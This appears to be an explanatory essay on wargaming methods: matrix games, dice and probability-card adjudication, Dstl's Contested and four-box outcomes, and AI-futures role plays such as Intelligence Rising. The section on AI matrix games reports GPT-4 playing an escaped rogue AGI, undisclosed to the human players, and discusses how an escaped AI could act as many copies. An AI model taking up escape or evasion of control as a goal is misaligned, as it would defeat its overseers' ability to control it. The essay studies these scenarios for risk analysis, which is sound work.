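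RAND is considering a slower version of this, in which players' recommendations would change the game for later groups but not for themselves. It has already made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, based on what earlier groups said. In future runs, it may give players the ability to trace the attack, which the first four groups asked for, or a country that has invested in protecting its infrastructure.

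## How does a matrix game turn arguments into events?

Because RAND prepared the second turn in advance, nobody had to work out what the players' decisions would have caused. In a matrix game, the players work this out themselves by arguing about one action at a time, and each player has to start from the result of the previous action.

### An idea from 1988

Chris Engle, an American psychiatric social worker, invented the matrix game because he wanted one player to be able to take the part of a whole country. According to an account that Lo (1999) forwarded to a mailing list for designers of online games, people told Engle that only a system based on numbers would work, but he built one out of words. The handbook of Wargame Developments, a British society of hobbyists, explains that the original "matrix" was a set of verbal cues for building arguments, which included "supply lines" and "love".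 Bob Cordery (2016), in *28 years later*, recalls running a game in 1991 about the Peninsular War with a pack of 54 cue cards, which players no longer needed after a couple of turns.

Matrix games almost certainly began in 1988. Engle published his first two articles on the idea in the May and July 1988 issues of *The Nugget*, and hobbyists tried to play a matrix game at a conference that year. Engle also gives 1988 in *free engle matrix games*, and Major Tom Mouat (2020) writes in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* that he began running them himself that year. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016) instead gives 1986, and opanalytics.ca's *Adjudication* gives the early 1990s, perhaps because Engle published rule booklets in 1992.

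Mouat went on to command the UK's defence wargaming school. The Game Crafter, which sells a kit for designing matrix games, lists among its users the CIA, the US Army War College, the UK Foreign Office and the Vancouver Olympics' security planners. Engle (2026) has since put four games online, using AI tools to write the code because he didn't know how to program.

### One action from start to finish

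Mouat recommends six to eight actors, each with one action per turn. On their turn, a player says what happens, what measurable effect it has and why it should succeed. In an example from Wargame Developments, the Duke of Wellington fortifies a town, which improves its defences. He can do this because he has trained men, an experienced engineer and money from London.

Having to state a measurable effect stops players from making vague claims. In the invented hospital emergency, nobody knows what to do next if the criminal group "causes panic", but the hospital network and the supplier can both respond if it halves admissions at the eastern hospitals for three days.

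The other players then give any reasons why the action might fail. Mouat compares this to a court of law, in which each side has its say and then keeps quiet. If nobody objects, the action succeeds automatically. If somebody objects and the action fails, the objection serves as the explanation, so the group doesn't have to invent one afterwards.

Players can argue about almost anything, including other actors' forces, the weather and public opinion. A player can't give orders to somebody else's army, but can argue that its morale is low because it hasn't been paid for months. Players can't use an argument to make another player agree to something, so someone who wants the health minister's support has to ask the person playing that role, usually between turns.

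A successful action becomes an established fact, and players can use it as a reason in later arguments. Mouat distinguishes such facts from reasonable assumptions. For example, everyone may assume that trained police would defeat unarmed protesters. A player who wants the protesters to win must first argue successfully that they have weapons, large numbers, or a speaker who has roused them.

Facts last until a later action changes them. At the end of each turn the facilitator reviews what has changed and continues anything that nobody has stopped, such as a flow of refugees from a city where there is fighting. The group may also agree on side effects that no player intended. *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* therefore treats the "matrix" as the players' shared picture of the game world. This picture grows with each successful argument, and by the fourth or fifth turn the players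 have created much of it.

### Who decides whether it worked?

The simplest method is to let an umpire decide after hearing the arguments. This works well if the players don't know much about the subject, and it lets the umpire keep the results in line with research. But Mouat warns that it can make a game feel scripted, and players who think the umpire is responsible for everything may learn little from their own decisions.

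The group can instead talk until it reaches a consensus. That can take a long time, even among professionals, so it is often quicker to agree on how likely the action is to succeed and then roll dice. A panel of experts can decide technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible.

Hobbyists mostly use weighted dice. The player rolls two ordinary dice and needs a total of 7 or more. Each good reason in favour adds one to the roll, and each good reason against subtracts one. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, which gives these chances:

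| Balance of reasons | Total needed on the dice | Ways to roll it, out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more in favour | 5 or more | 30 | 83.3% |
| One more in favour | 6 or more | 26 | 72.2% |
| Even | 7 or more | 21 | 58.3% |
| One more against | 8 or more | 15 | 41.7% |
| Two more against | 9 or more | 10 | 27.8% |

An action is more likely to succeed than to fail when the reasons for and against it are evenly balanced. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias" and likes it because it keeps the story moving. A facilitator who prefers an even chance can roll a red die and a green one and count only half of the sevens as successes, for example those in which the red die is higher.

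When the arguments are evenly balanced, one extra objection lowers an action's chance of success by 16.7 percentage points, while one extra reason in favour raises it by only 13.9. The facilitator also decides what counts as a good reason, and may give a compelling one two points or treat three feeble ones as a single point, so the calculated odds depend on one person's opinion of the discussion.

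### Why Mouat changed to cards

Mouat used to rely on weighted dice regularly. He would form his own view of the arguments, adjust it to the general feeling in the room and roll the dice. The method was quick and anyone who had played a board game understood it, but he came to worry that it wasted much of what the other people knew.

His reasoning draws on James Surowiecki's popular book about the wisdom of crowds. A group tends to make good estimates if its members have different information, judge independently and draw on their own specialist knowledge, and if there is some way to combine their answers. Weighted dice do badly on the last point, because the facilitator combines the answers by intuition. (Mouat also cites studies of role-play as a forecasting method.)

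A matrix game can use probability cards to help decide whether an action succeeds. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* (2017) contains cards for 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent. After the arguments, everyone present, including people who aren't playing an actor, picks a card without discussion, and they all reveal their cards at once. The facilitator combines the cards into a single figure, and somebody rolls percentage dice. Unlike a total on two dice, the cards also give the organisers a record of how likely each participant thought the action was to succeed.

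The participants' judgements are still only partly independent, since everybody has just heard the same arguments from the same confident speakers. Competitive players may also vote for whatever helps them, so Mouat suggests it may be necessary to stop them from voting on their own actions. Jones adds in *Expressing Uncertainty* that the results depend on how well players express or hide their doubts.

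Each card has a verbal label and a number, and the number is less likely to be misunderstood. The deck calls 50 per cent "probable", which many people would take to mean a higher chance. In his slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat observes that English has no adjective that most people understand as a 30 per cent chance of success.

How the facilitator combines the cards can matter more than any of this. Suppose seven people estimate the chance that the hospital network can repair its ordering system within a day. Four choose 70 per cent, and the other three, who have worked with hospital computers, choose 10 per cent. The mode (the most common card) and the median (the middle card when all seven are in order) are both 70 per cent, while the mean is 44.3 per cent. If one of the four then changes to 10 per cent, the mode and median both drop to 10 per cent, but the mean drops only to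 35.7 per cent.

Mouat prefers the mode or the median, mainly because they are quicker to find. The mean may be a figure that nobody in the room believes, but it takes the minority's opinion into account. In an exercise that crosses several fields, the minority may be the only people who understand the problem. Whichever figure the facilitator uses for the roll, if three people choose 10 per cent and the rest choose 70, the facilitator has good reason to ask the three why. Mouat allows a quick discussion of cards that are far from the others.

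Even with cards, he would rather roll two ordinary dice than percentage dice, because people who don't play games find them easier to follow. A 70 per cent card needs a roll of 6 or more, and a 90 per cent card needs 4 or more. The true chances are 72.2 and 91.7 per cent, which is close enough for estimates made in a few seconds.

### Three actions in the hospital emergency

In the scripted version of the hospital emergency, the players noticed that a fake recording could distort the supply of intravenous fluid, but the criminals couldn't take advantage of this as they can in a matrix game. Mouat allows even an earthquake to be an actor, so an epidemiologist can play the outbreak. The game starts after the first recording has emptied some of the waiting rooms, and it uses weighted dice.

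| Action | Measurable effect | Reasons for | Reasons against | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group releases recordings in which officials say the eastern hospitals have closed | Admissions in the east fall by half for three days | The first recording worked; new voices take minutes to make | Officials have warned people about fakes; some patients will telephone to check | 58.3% |
| Supplier shares out its remaining fluid according to admissions | Deliveries arrive by morning, with half the usual amount for the east | Hospitals still report admissions by telephone; the lorries are ready | Warehouse staff must find the stock without computers | 72.2% |
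| Outbreak spreads in the homes of people who stayed away | On day four, more patients reach the eastern hospitals than they have fluid to treat | Sick people infect the relatives they live with | People at home meet fewer strangers; some of those infected won't be ill yet | 41.7% |

During the second action, a hospital manager objects that the eastern hospitals will run short. The facilitator doesn't subtract anything for this, because under Mouat's rules a player who objects to an action's consequences concedes that the action would work. The supplier has no better figures, so it goes ahead. The manager's objection gives the epidemiologist the idea for the third action. The route to harm has now passed through public communication, logistics and epidemiology, and nobody, including the criminals, planned the whole of it.

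The chance that all three actions succeed is the product of the three figures:

0.583 × 0.722 × 0.417 = 0.176, or 17.6 per cent

This multiplication is valid only if each chance is conditional, meaning that the players judged it assuming the earlier actions had succeeded. Here they did, because they had just watched those actions succeed. If the epidemiologist had estimated the third chance before the game, it would probably have been much lower, since the eastern hospitals normally have plenty of fluid. Multiplying three unconditional estimates like that would not give the chance that all three actions succeed.

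The calculation also assumes that no other player interferes. The health ministry and the hospital network also act in the same turn, and either might tell the supplier to use last week's admissions instead. The figure of 17.6 per cent therefore applies only if neither does anything that affects this sequence, and players in a game usually do.

The result measures what this group found convincing, not the chance that the same thing would happen in a real city. If somebody had thought of one more good objection to the first action, the product would have fallen to 12.5 per cent. Mouat also advises giving a bonus to any action that builds on an earlier success, because this helps the story along. Giving the second and third actions this bonus, at one point each, would raise the product to 28.4 per cent without anyone learning anything new about hospitals.

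That bonus is reasonable in a game meant to produce a coherent story, but it tends to make long chains of events look more likely than the separate arguments justify. The list of reasons is the more useful product of these three actions, and the ministry can check it without knowing whether the chance is 12 or 28 per cent.

### How players leave the script

Cordery describes an example from *Save Gordon!*, a game about the siege of Khartoum in the 1880s, when the Mahdi's army surrounded a British general in Sudan. A player on the Mahdi's side argued that a Home Rule Bill had failed in London, the government had fallen and its successor had ordered a withdrawal. The umpire took this argument seriously. The British players defeated it, but that used up their own arguments for the turn, so they couldn't advance.

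A designer listing expected actions for a siege in the desert might well have left out Irish politics. A matrix game has no list of permitted moves, so the player could raise it. The attempt changed the game even though it failed, whereas in a scripted exercise the same remark would only have gone into the notes.

Cordery remembers a player whose first argument was that he had won. The argument failed because he couldn't give three reasons for it. Requiring players to explain how something would happen removes a lot of wishful thinking and gives other specialists a mechanism to examine instead of just a prediction.

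Designers can prompt new chains of events without writing them. Mouat suggests giving each player a card with a general crisis on it and letting them decide how to use it. In his example, from a game about global infrastructure, China and Russia have opened a trade route through the melting Arctic. The player for India holds a card marked "Extreme Weather" and argues that a storm sinks two huge Chinese container ships, which frightens investors away from the route. Another player could later use the same weather against India by arguing that floods in Bangladesh drive people across the border.

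The designers' choices still strongly influence what happens in the game. Mouat finds that inexperienced players mostly propose military actions if all the counters on the map are military units. In a hospital game whose map shows only computer networks, players would probably propose a lot of hacking and very little epidemiology. The choice of actors matters as much, because a group that nobody plays takes no actions. If nobody had played the outbreak, the third action in the example might never have come up.

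### What the rules make difficult

Limiting each actor to one action per turn forces players to choose what matters most. Mouat considers that choice one of the main things to learn from a game, and assumes the actor's other work continues in the background. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* notes that some players have great difficulty with the rule. It also fits badly with attacks that depend on doing several things at once, such as disabling a hospital's computers and telephones in the same hour. The attacker would have to do these one after the other, and the defenders could respond in between.

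The pace is also fast. Mouat wants at least six turns, so that players face the consequences of their earlier actions, and no more than half an hour per turn. With six actors, each action gets about five minutes for the proposal, the objections and the result. He advises facilitators to refuse if a senior officer wants to stop and explore an interesting point, and to note the point for later. A matrix game can therefore identify a promising route without establishing much about it. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, points out that settling actions by discussion takes up every participant's time, not just the referees'. Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, has criticised the format for other drawbacks of relying on quick judgements.

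Players normally argue in public, so their opponents hear the plan. Mouat allows secret arguments, which a player writes down and gives to the facilitator, but only for deceptions that another actor might later fall for. His example is from the 2017 French presidential election, when Emmanuel Macron's campaign filled an email server with fake documents for hackers to steal. Players have to argue for most other actions openly. If the criminal group wants to spend three turns quietly gaining access to the supplier's network, the cybersecurity agency's player will know from the first turn and must pretend not to, which people aren't very good at.

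The requirement that arguments be plausible may be the most serious limit for anyone looking for unfamiliar dangers. The umpires described by Wargame Developments weigh arguments by historical precedent, personal experience and their own judgement, and a new kind of harm from AI has little precedent. A reader who commented on Cordery's account raised a similar doubt about historical games, asking whether a well-founded argument was simply one that matched the accepted version of events or the umpire's version.

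The choice between dice and cards affects whether an unlikely action can succeed. With weighted dice, an action that has three more reasons against it than for it still succeeds one time in six, so a strange idea occasionally becomes a fact that everybody has to deal with. With cards, such an action can't succeed if most people choose 0 per cent and the facilitator uses the mode. Mouat argues that cards make better use of what the group knows, but dice, though cruder, may sometimes be better for finding routes that the group doesn't expect.

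### Matrix games about AI

Few matrix games about the risks of AI have been published. *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (Griffin and Riggs, 2024) describes one called *QuAI Sera Sera*. Six people played social, national and economic powers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played ADA, a recently escaped AGI. A human operator passed messages between GPT-4 and the game, and the six didn't know that GPT-4 was playing ADA. An umpire settled each action with dice, adjusted for the arguments for and against it.

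Griffin and Riggs judged GPT-4's play confident and competent, and models have improved a lot since. Having a model play the escaped AI means no human player has to imagine how it would think. But the model's choices may not be a good guide to what a real escaped AI would do, because language models learn about rogue AIs largely from the same stories as everyone else. A single game also can't show whether the format finds routes that a discussion would miss.

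An AI is an awkward actor for a matrix game because it might run as thousands of copies and do many things at once, while the usual rules give it one action per turn. Mouat mentions letting a dominant actor argue twice, or once with double effect, but prefers to choose actors so that the sides are roughly equal. In a game about an escaped AGI, making the sides equal would assume away much of the problem.

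Games about people who misuse AI fit the rules of a matrix game more easily. In the European exercises of Shamir and colleagues, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. A matrix game could use the same scenario and add a player who acts for the criminals in response to the cabinet's decisions.

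## Why did Dstl add fixed outcomes to the matrix game?

In such a game, half a dozen people would argue about each action for about five minutes, and the result would depend on what they happened to know about cyberattacks. This worries the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a UK Ministry of Defence agency that often uses matrix games. According to Dstl's *Defence Wargaming Centre*, the laboratory runs wargames for customers ranging from front-line forces to the Cabinet Office.

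Dstl also supported the design of the Matrix Game Construction Kit, by Rex Brynen, Thomas Fisher and Tom Mouat. Board Game Directory's *MaGCK* lists hundreds of tokens and stickers, map tiles, dice and two complete games, one about contemporary Iraq and one about plotting a coup. The kit's card deck includes the probability cards that Mouat uses to pool a group's estimates.

Dstl's criticisms come from a talk that two of its analysts, Mike Bagwell and Rikki Parsons, gave at Sandhurst on 6 September 2023 during Connections UK (2023), a conference for professional wargamers. Their slides, *Beyond the Matrix* (Dstl, 2023), start with the strengths of matrix games, which can represent a complicated problem quickly. Analysts can use one early in a study to define the problem, identify what affects what and draw out experts' judgement, then examine the results with more structured games.

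### What goes wrong

The hardest problem to fix is what Dstl calls "unknown unknowns". Players can propose anything, usually with little data to guide them, and neither they nor the adjudicator can tell what they are missing. In the invented hospital emergency, for example, the health ministry might switch to telephone ordering when nobody at the table knows that the hospitals' telephones run over the network the ministry has just disconnected. The action would succeed because nobody objects, and the players may then spend three turns building on something that couldn't have happened.

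Players also tend to focus on the subjects they know best. If four of them are computer security specialists and one is an epidemiologist, they will probably describe the criminals' malware in detail and give the disease only a sentence at the end of each turn.

Actors usually get one action per turn whatever their size, so a small criminal gang can act as often as a ministry with thousands of staff. Mouat's assumption about background work does little to correct this distortion, because much of the ministry's work in an emergency would be new.

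Dstl also finds that adjudicators judge similar actions differently from one game to the next, and sometimes within a game. In a game with weighted dice, a player might give two good reasons for an action and hear three weak objections. The action has a 72.2 per cent chance of success if the facilitator treats the objections as a single point, but only 41.7 per cent if the facilitator counts them separately. If two groups reach different endings, an analyst can't easily tell whether the players or the facilitators caused the difference, especially if nobody wrote down the reasons for each ruling.

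An adjudicator's background can also bias every result in the same direction. Someone who has spent a career in network security may accept that repairs take a week but doubt that a fake recording could empty a waiting room. Dstl warns that probability cards, which should reduce this bias, may instead reinforce group-think. If everyone has read the same alarming article about cloned voices, ten cards marked 70 per cent may provide little more information than one.

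The last criticism is that matrix games can be "quite hostile and unwelcoming". Players have to defend their ideas in front of the people who will judge them, which favours confident speakers. Dstl has signed the Derby House Principles, a set of commitments on diversity in wargaming, and raises this as a matter of inclusion. A hostile game can also damage the results, because a junior pharmacist who knows how hospitals ration fluid may not contradict a general.

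Bagwell and Parsons describe matrix games as they had most often seen them used, and they accept that good design can address many of these problems. Some remedies look simple. A facilitator could collect written objections before anyone speaks, give the ministry two actions, or hand out a page of facts about hospital supplies, though the person who writes that page may not know about the telephones either.

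### A matrix game with a booklet

In 2021 Dstl began looking for a strategic game that would be easier to repeat and compare. It also wanted one that officials could play in a crisis without any wargaming experts in the room. The result was Contested, which Dstl describes as "essentially a Matrix Game with rigid adjudication".

The game comes with maps, player boards and four scenarios. Players have personal objectives and different starting conditions, so the actors are no longer equal by default. An extensive list of actions guides their choices, and they submit their orders on forms. The adjudicator looks up each action in a booklet that gives its chances, its possible effects and a description of the result. Experienced adjudicators may elaborate on the description. A separate phase deals with armed conflict.

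Dstl developed these outcomes with specialist advice, peer review and extensive playtesting. Experts can therefore contribute even if they need a day to look up a figure or dislike speaking in public. The forms record what each player ordered. Anyone who distrusts a figure in the booklet can find and change it, which is much harder to do with an adjudicator's intuition.

### How the four boxes work

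Contested uses a "four box" system to determine outcomes. Mouat (2013) described a method of that name for military planners in *The 4-Box Approach*. Planners often calculated an operation's chance of success without asking what success would look like. His example is a special forces raid on a terrorist group's leader.

The group starts with an overall chance of success and then describes four results. "Success" means that the soldiers capture or kill the leader with few casualties. "Common failure" is the most likely way for the raid to fail. Usually this means the raid never happens, perhaps because equipment breaks or the target moves. In a "disaster", the consequences go far beyond the people involved, as they did when the United States abandoned its attempt to rescue hostages in Tehran in 1980. An "unfortunate success" kills the leader but causes so much other damage that newspapers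 around the world report it.

The four chances must add up to 100 per cent. If the group gives disaster and unfortunate success the same chance, Mouat advises it to think again, because unfortunate success is usually more likely. He then hands the dice to the player who would be responsible for the operation and asks whether the risks are acceptable. The player may decide to commit more resources or wait for a better moment. Mouat thinks this may be the most important step, and nobody rolls the dice until it is finished.

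With invented figures, the health ministry's order to disconnect the hospitals might look like this:

| Box | What happens | Chance | Roll on percentage dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The disruption stops and hospitals order by telephone | 45% | 1–45 |
| Unfortunate success | The disruption stops, but so do case reports, and the city loses track of the outbreak | 20% | 46–65 |
| Common failure | Several hospitals wait for written confirmation and stay connected | 30% | 66–95 |
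| Disaster | The disconnection also shuts down equipment in intensive care | 5% | 96–100 |

A simple roll for success would give the order a 65 per cent chance of working, but it would not show that 31 per cent of successful disconnections (20 out of 65) leave the epidemiologists without data. Unfortunate success is probably the most useful box for finding routes that cross several fields, because someone has to imagine an action working as intended and still causing harm.

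In Mouat's method, the group fills in the boxes during play, when it knows the current situation. Dstl's designers set the chances and effects in Contested before play. They had more time to think, but could include only the unfortunate successes they had thought of.

Fixed chances also make the results less repeatable than they might seem. Using the figures in the table, two groups that both order the disconnection would land in the same box only about a third of the time:

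0.45² + 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.05² = 0.335, or 33.5 per cent

An analyst who wanted to compare the two groups' decisions could give them the same dice rolls.

### What the list adds and leaves out

Dstl calls the added structure a "handrail" that helps players consider options beyond their immediate expertise. In a matrix game without it, a security specialist playing the health ministry might propose one network repair after another and never think of asking pharmacists to ration fluid. The specialist could choose that option if it were on a list.

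But the list of outcomes also reflects the designers' idea of what is possible. Dstl says it designed the outcomes "to drive gameplay towards certain types of situation and avoid others". That seems reasonable in a game about competition between states, because the designers know roughly which situations officials need to think about. In a game about an unfamiliar danger from AI, the designers might steer players away from the situations they were looking for.

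If a player wants to do something that isn't on the list, the adjudicator has to improvise, which Dstl was trying to avoid.

Players can still combine listed actions in ways that nobody planned, but it is hard to work out what a combination would do. If a list had 40 actions with four boxes each, a small team could write and check the 160 results. But 40 actions make 780 pairs, and four boxes for each pair would require 3,120 results.

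The supplier's decision to allocate fluid by admissions, for example, does serious harm only when combined with the fake recording. A designer assessing that decision alone would probably have given it a high chance of success. The designer could add an exception for unreliable admissions figures, but anyone who thought of the exception would already have found most of the route.

Fixed outcomes still leave room for different stories. *Wargaming Insights from UK PONI-Dstl Event for Early Career Professionals*, published by RUSI, a defence think tank in London, describes three teams that played a nuclear version of Contested. Most of the players had little experience of wargaming. All three teams began with the same scenario but ended with distinct games and outcomes. RUSI credits the players' diversity of thought, though chance may also have contributed. It doesn't report whether any team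 surprised the designers. Contested remains in use, and RUSI (2026) invited applications this summer for another nuclear session, again with no experience required.

### The case for more argument

In February 2022, Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the US research organisation CNA, had proposed a very different remedy. He gave a talk called "Leaving the Matrix Behind" at the US Naval War College's online forum on adjudication. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) summarise the talk in *War Gaming Research Forum*.

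Sepinsky still thought matrix games worked well with few players, on subjects where nobody knows the figures a model would need, and for discovering relationships that nobody has yet modelled. An exercise on AI risk often fits that description. He complained that players' orders didn't match one another or lacked detail, and that players had trouble with priorities. Like Dstl, he blamed much of this on the limits of players' knowledge.

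Dstl wanted to eliminate quick judgements by adjudicators, but Sepinsky wanted to improve them. In his "Debate Style" method, experts argue openly about what the players' actions would cause, then compromise on a plausible outcome. He expected this to be much more robust than dice alone, provided there were enough experts who knew the subject.

He also doubted that more accurate models would make a game's story much more accurate, because people are bad at predicting their own decisions. Even a minister who played the game might choose differently in a real crisis. If he is right, careful percentages add little to a game's value as a forecast. They can still help an analyst compare two runs, even if both use the same wrong percentage.

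Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication at the college, pointed out to the same forum that experts also follow rules, but keep them in their heads and base them on personal experience. This supports Dstl's case for writing the rules down so that other people can question them, although a guess is no better informed for being written down.

Cyber and space operations are hard to adjudicate under either approach. Sepinsky asked what taking down a constellation of satellites would do to forces in the field, and called the effects of surveillance and reconnaissance one of the biggest problems in adjudication. Burns and colleagues add that wargamers lack rules or tables for how information operations affect public opinion. In slides from 2025, Mouat classes cyber, influence, politics and morale as "unmeasurable" engagements, which make up most of the hospital emergency.

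Rigid rules are easier to defend when they cover things that can be measured. GLOW, a wargame in the programme of Connections UK (2025), includes a rule that a depot with four ten-ton lorries can deliver 120 tons over 40 kilometres of road in 24 hours. A sceptical player can check that figure with a map and a timetable. Checking how many patients would stay at home because of a cloned voice is much harder, and the answer may change with the next voice model.

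### Dstl's later games

Dstl has continued to develop games that people can play without an expert. In September 2026 it launched *Defending Defender*, based on Russia's attempt to disrupt the passage of a British warship near Crimea in 2021. The game takes about 45 minutes and needs no facilitator. Its subject, influence, is hard to measure, but the results don't have to be precise because the game teaches principles that the instructors already know.

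For less familiar problems, the laboratory still relies on people's judgement during play. RUSI's *Wargaming Climate Change* describes the Ministry of Defence's first climate-focused strategic wargame, held in 2024. It lasted a day and a half, and each turn represented a year. Dstl's adjudicators reviewed every team's actions before updating the map and setting the scene for the next turn. Some teams planned ahead, while others faced so many overlapping crises that they never left a state of emergency.

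Dstl (2025) outlines a climate game that combines both approaches to explore cascading effects and encourage different disciplines to work together. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, prepared projections of the weather and sea ice before the game. Control used some scripted weather events and made up others on the day.

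## What happens when players may try almost anything?

In Dstl's climate game, the control team invented some of the weather on the day. In free play, the control team invents nearly everything except the players' own actions, because nobody knows beforehand what the players will do.

### One turn of free play

Each player first gets a private brief with the actor's goals and anything the actor knows that the others don't. For Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the future of AI, the facilitator sometimes met every player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role together. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the turns that followed, in which teams negotiated with one another, then took some actions in private and others in public. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes using a random number generator. Teams learned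 secret results directly and the rest from a "world update" at the start of the next turn.

Some games also have players act simultaneously. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, wrote rules for a retreat game in which five teams talk openly, make private deals, and then each submit one to three secret actions. A team can therefore break a promise it has just made aloud. In a matrix game, by contrast, players hear the result of one action before they choose the next.

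In the invented hospital emergency, suppose that a fake recording has emptied waiting rooms in the east of the city and the eastern hospitals are short of intravenous fluid. During the negotiation, the hospital network tells the health ministry that these hospitals will stay open, and the supplier promises them a lorry-load of fluid. The network's players then work out that the fluid will run out anyway if all the patients come back at once. They have five minutes left and don't tell anybody. The teams hand in these actions:

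| Actor | Private goal | Secret action |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Restore trust in official announcements | Announces that the eastern hospitals are open |
| Hospital network | Save as many patients as possible with the fluid it has | Closes the eastern hospitals to new patients, opens school halls nearby and gives salt solution to anyone who can drink |
| Supplier | Keep its contract with the network | Sends the lorry to the eastern hospitals |
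| Cybersecurity agency | Identify the criminals | Leaves one of the supplier's servers connected so that it can watch them |
| Criminal group | Make the supplier pay a ransom | Releases a recording in which an official says the eastern hospitals have closed |

Nobody had planned to use the school halls. The idea is medically sensible, since many dehydrated patients can recover without a drip. But the criminals' recording is now true, the ministry's announcement is now false, and the lorry is heading to a closed hospital.

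Control has about ten minutes to decide, without any figures, how many patients will find the halls, how fast the disease will spread among people on a gymnasium floor, and whom residents will believe the next day. It rules that half the patients reach the halls, the lorry loses four hours, and the local news reports that the recording was right and the ministry was wrong. Because the ministry and the hospitals contradicted each other, the criminals will be able to send frightened people to almost any address in the next turn.

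The game had no list of permitted actions, so the network's players could open the halls. They could have done so just as freely if control had used an epidemic model to work out the result. Dstl's Contested limits both what players may do and how their actions are ruled on. Intelligence Rising began with hardly any restrictions on either, and its designers later added some to both.

### Intelligence Rising without rules

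Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) first tried the role play in July 2017. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that the game was "completely unstructured" until mid-2019. Players chose their own roles, which included presidents, technology companies, armies, campaign groups and the United Nations. They could do anything they had time for. A game covered 4 to 16 years in four to eight turns.

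The organisers asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something that the player thinks the actor has only a 10 per cent chance of doing. This is less odd than it sounds. Suppose a game contains 30 decisions, each with a 10 per cent chance of going in an unlikely direction, and the decisions don't affect one another. The chance that all 30 go as expected is then:

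0.9³⁰ = 0.042, or 4.2 per cent

A game in which every president always makes the obvious choice is a poor guide to the next ten years, even if each decision looks sensible.

In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a mostly contented public that relied on social services such as a universal basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Sources had told the *New York Times* that somebody had developed AGI, and the sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. Other games covered religion, social robots, the supply of computer hardware and the poaching of researchers, and a single game often touched on five or more topics like these.

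Because the roles and questions changed each time, Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across the games. The results also depended heavily on the facilitator's idea of how the world works, which the team tried to keep up to date by following AI research.

### What the designers added

In late summer 2019, a larger group spent five days at the Oxford institute giving the game a structure. They wanted to explore particular questions, such as how relations between the United States and China affect which AI technologies people build, and how far governments will pay for the damage their leading companies cause.

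The first structured version had eight roles: the president and defence chief of each country, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. A technology tree showed which advances players needed before they could attempt others. Each organisation had a limited amount of AI talent to divide among its projects, and rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. The shortage gave players something to compete for. A score called "world chaos" tracked global instability, including the harm that AI caused.

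Outside of research, players could still try whatever they liked, but each team could take only two of these "policy actions" per turn, so it had to prioritise. The facilitator decided the outcomes of these actions using numbers for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

Players also had trouble choosing from the technology tree as more projects became available. They chose at random, settled quickly for a project that seemed good enough, or aimed for a single distant technology. Avin and colleagues attributed some of this to the game, but thought that real laboratories might have the same trouble if AI speeds up research on AI. When the designers moved the game online in 2020, they cut the tree to two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in complicated environments. They also wrote conditions under which a team wins or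 everybody loses, and a set of "concerns", which are harms from AI that players may be able to reduce. The game now has five versions, including an educational board game, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

These additions determine much of how AI develops, and some of the harm it does, before play begins. Some players still got around them by proposing products that weren't in the game or founding new organisations. The political side of the game stayed almost as open as before, except for the limit of two actions.

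### Forty-three games, as three facilitators remember them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

The evidence comes from the game's three senior facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who was not a facilitator, led the process. He gave each facilitator the forms they had filled in after their own games, which were available for 17 of the 43 games. Each facilitator worked alone to list what decision-makers need to know about AI, what kept happening in the games, and how their own views had changed. The three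 then sorted their answers into groups together.

In most games, companies developed AI faster than governments could deal with the consequences. Governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared, and even their forward-looking policies tended to fall behind. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that the designers also saw companies stress safety when talking to governments but often give it low priority internally. The designers sometimes saw governments that believed they were losing the race use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced systems. International agreements also came up repeatedly, as did events that tested them.

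The first of these patterns is due in large part to the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early. Acting early was up to the players, and they mostly didn't, even after the same cycle had repeated several times in one game. This is still informative, although a team with two policy actions per turn has less room to prepare for the future than a real government with dozens of departments.

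The designers also chose to place dramatic advances in the near future, partly to make the game more engaging, and facilitators point out this bias in every debrief. Because the game assumes fast progress, its results aren't evidence that progress will be fast.

The study lists other limits. The three facilitators may have unintentionally pushed the story in particular directions. They also exchanged lessons regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. They sometimes handled the same kind of event differently, such as when a team nationalised a company or when they had to decide how safe an advanced AI system was. A ruling on safety could easily determine whether a game ended in catastrophe. All five conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. The study also leaves out games that used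 a "policy tree", which the designers introduced in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing AI.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, based its exercise on its scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building new AI, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The written version has two endings, and the exercise lets participants look for others.

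Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon session with about a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and another the entire "AI safety ecosystem". Each round took 30 minutes and represented a few months. The players decided what their characters would do, with guidance from a facilitator who was part of the project. AI improved at the pace in the forecast, so the facilitator only had to work out what people did about it.

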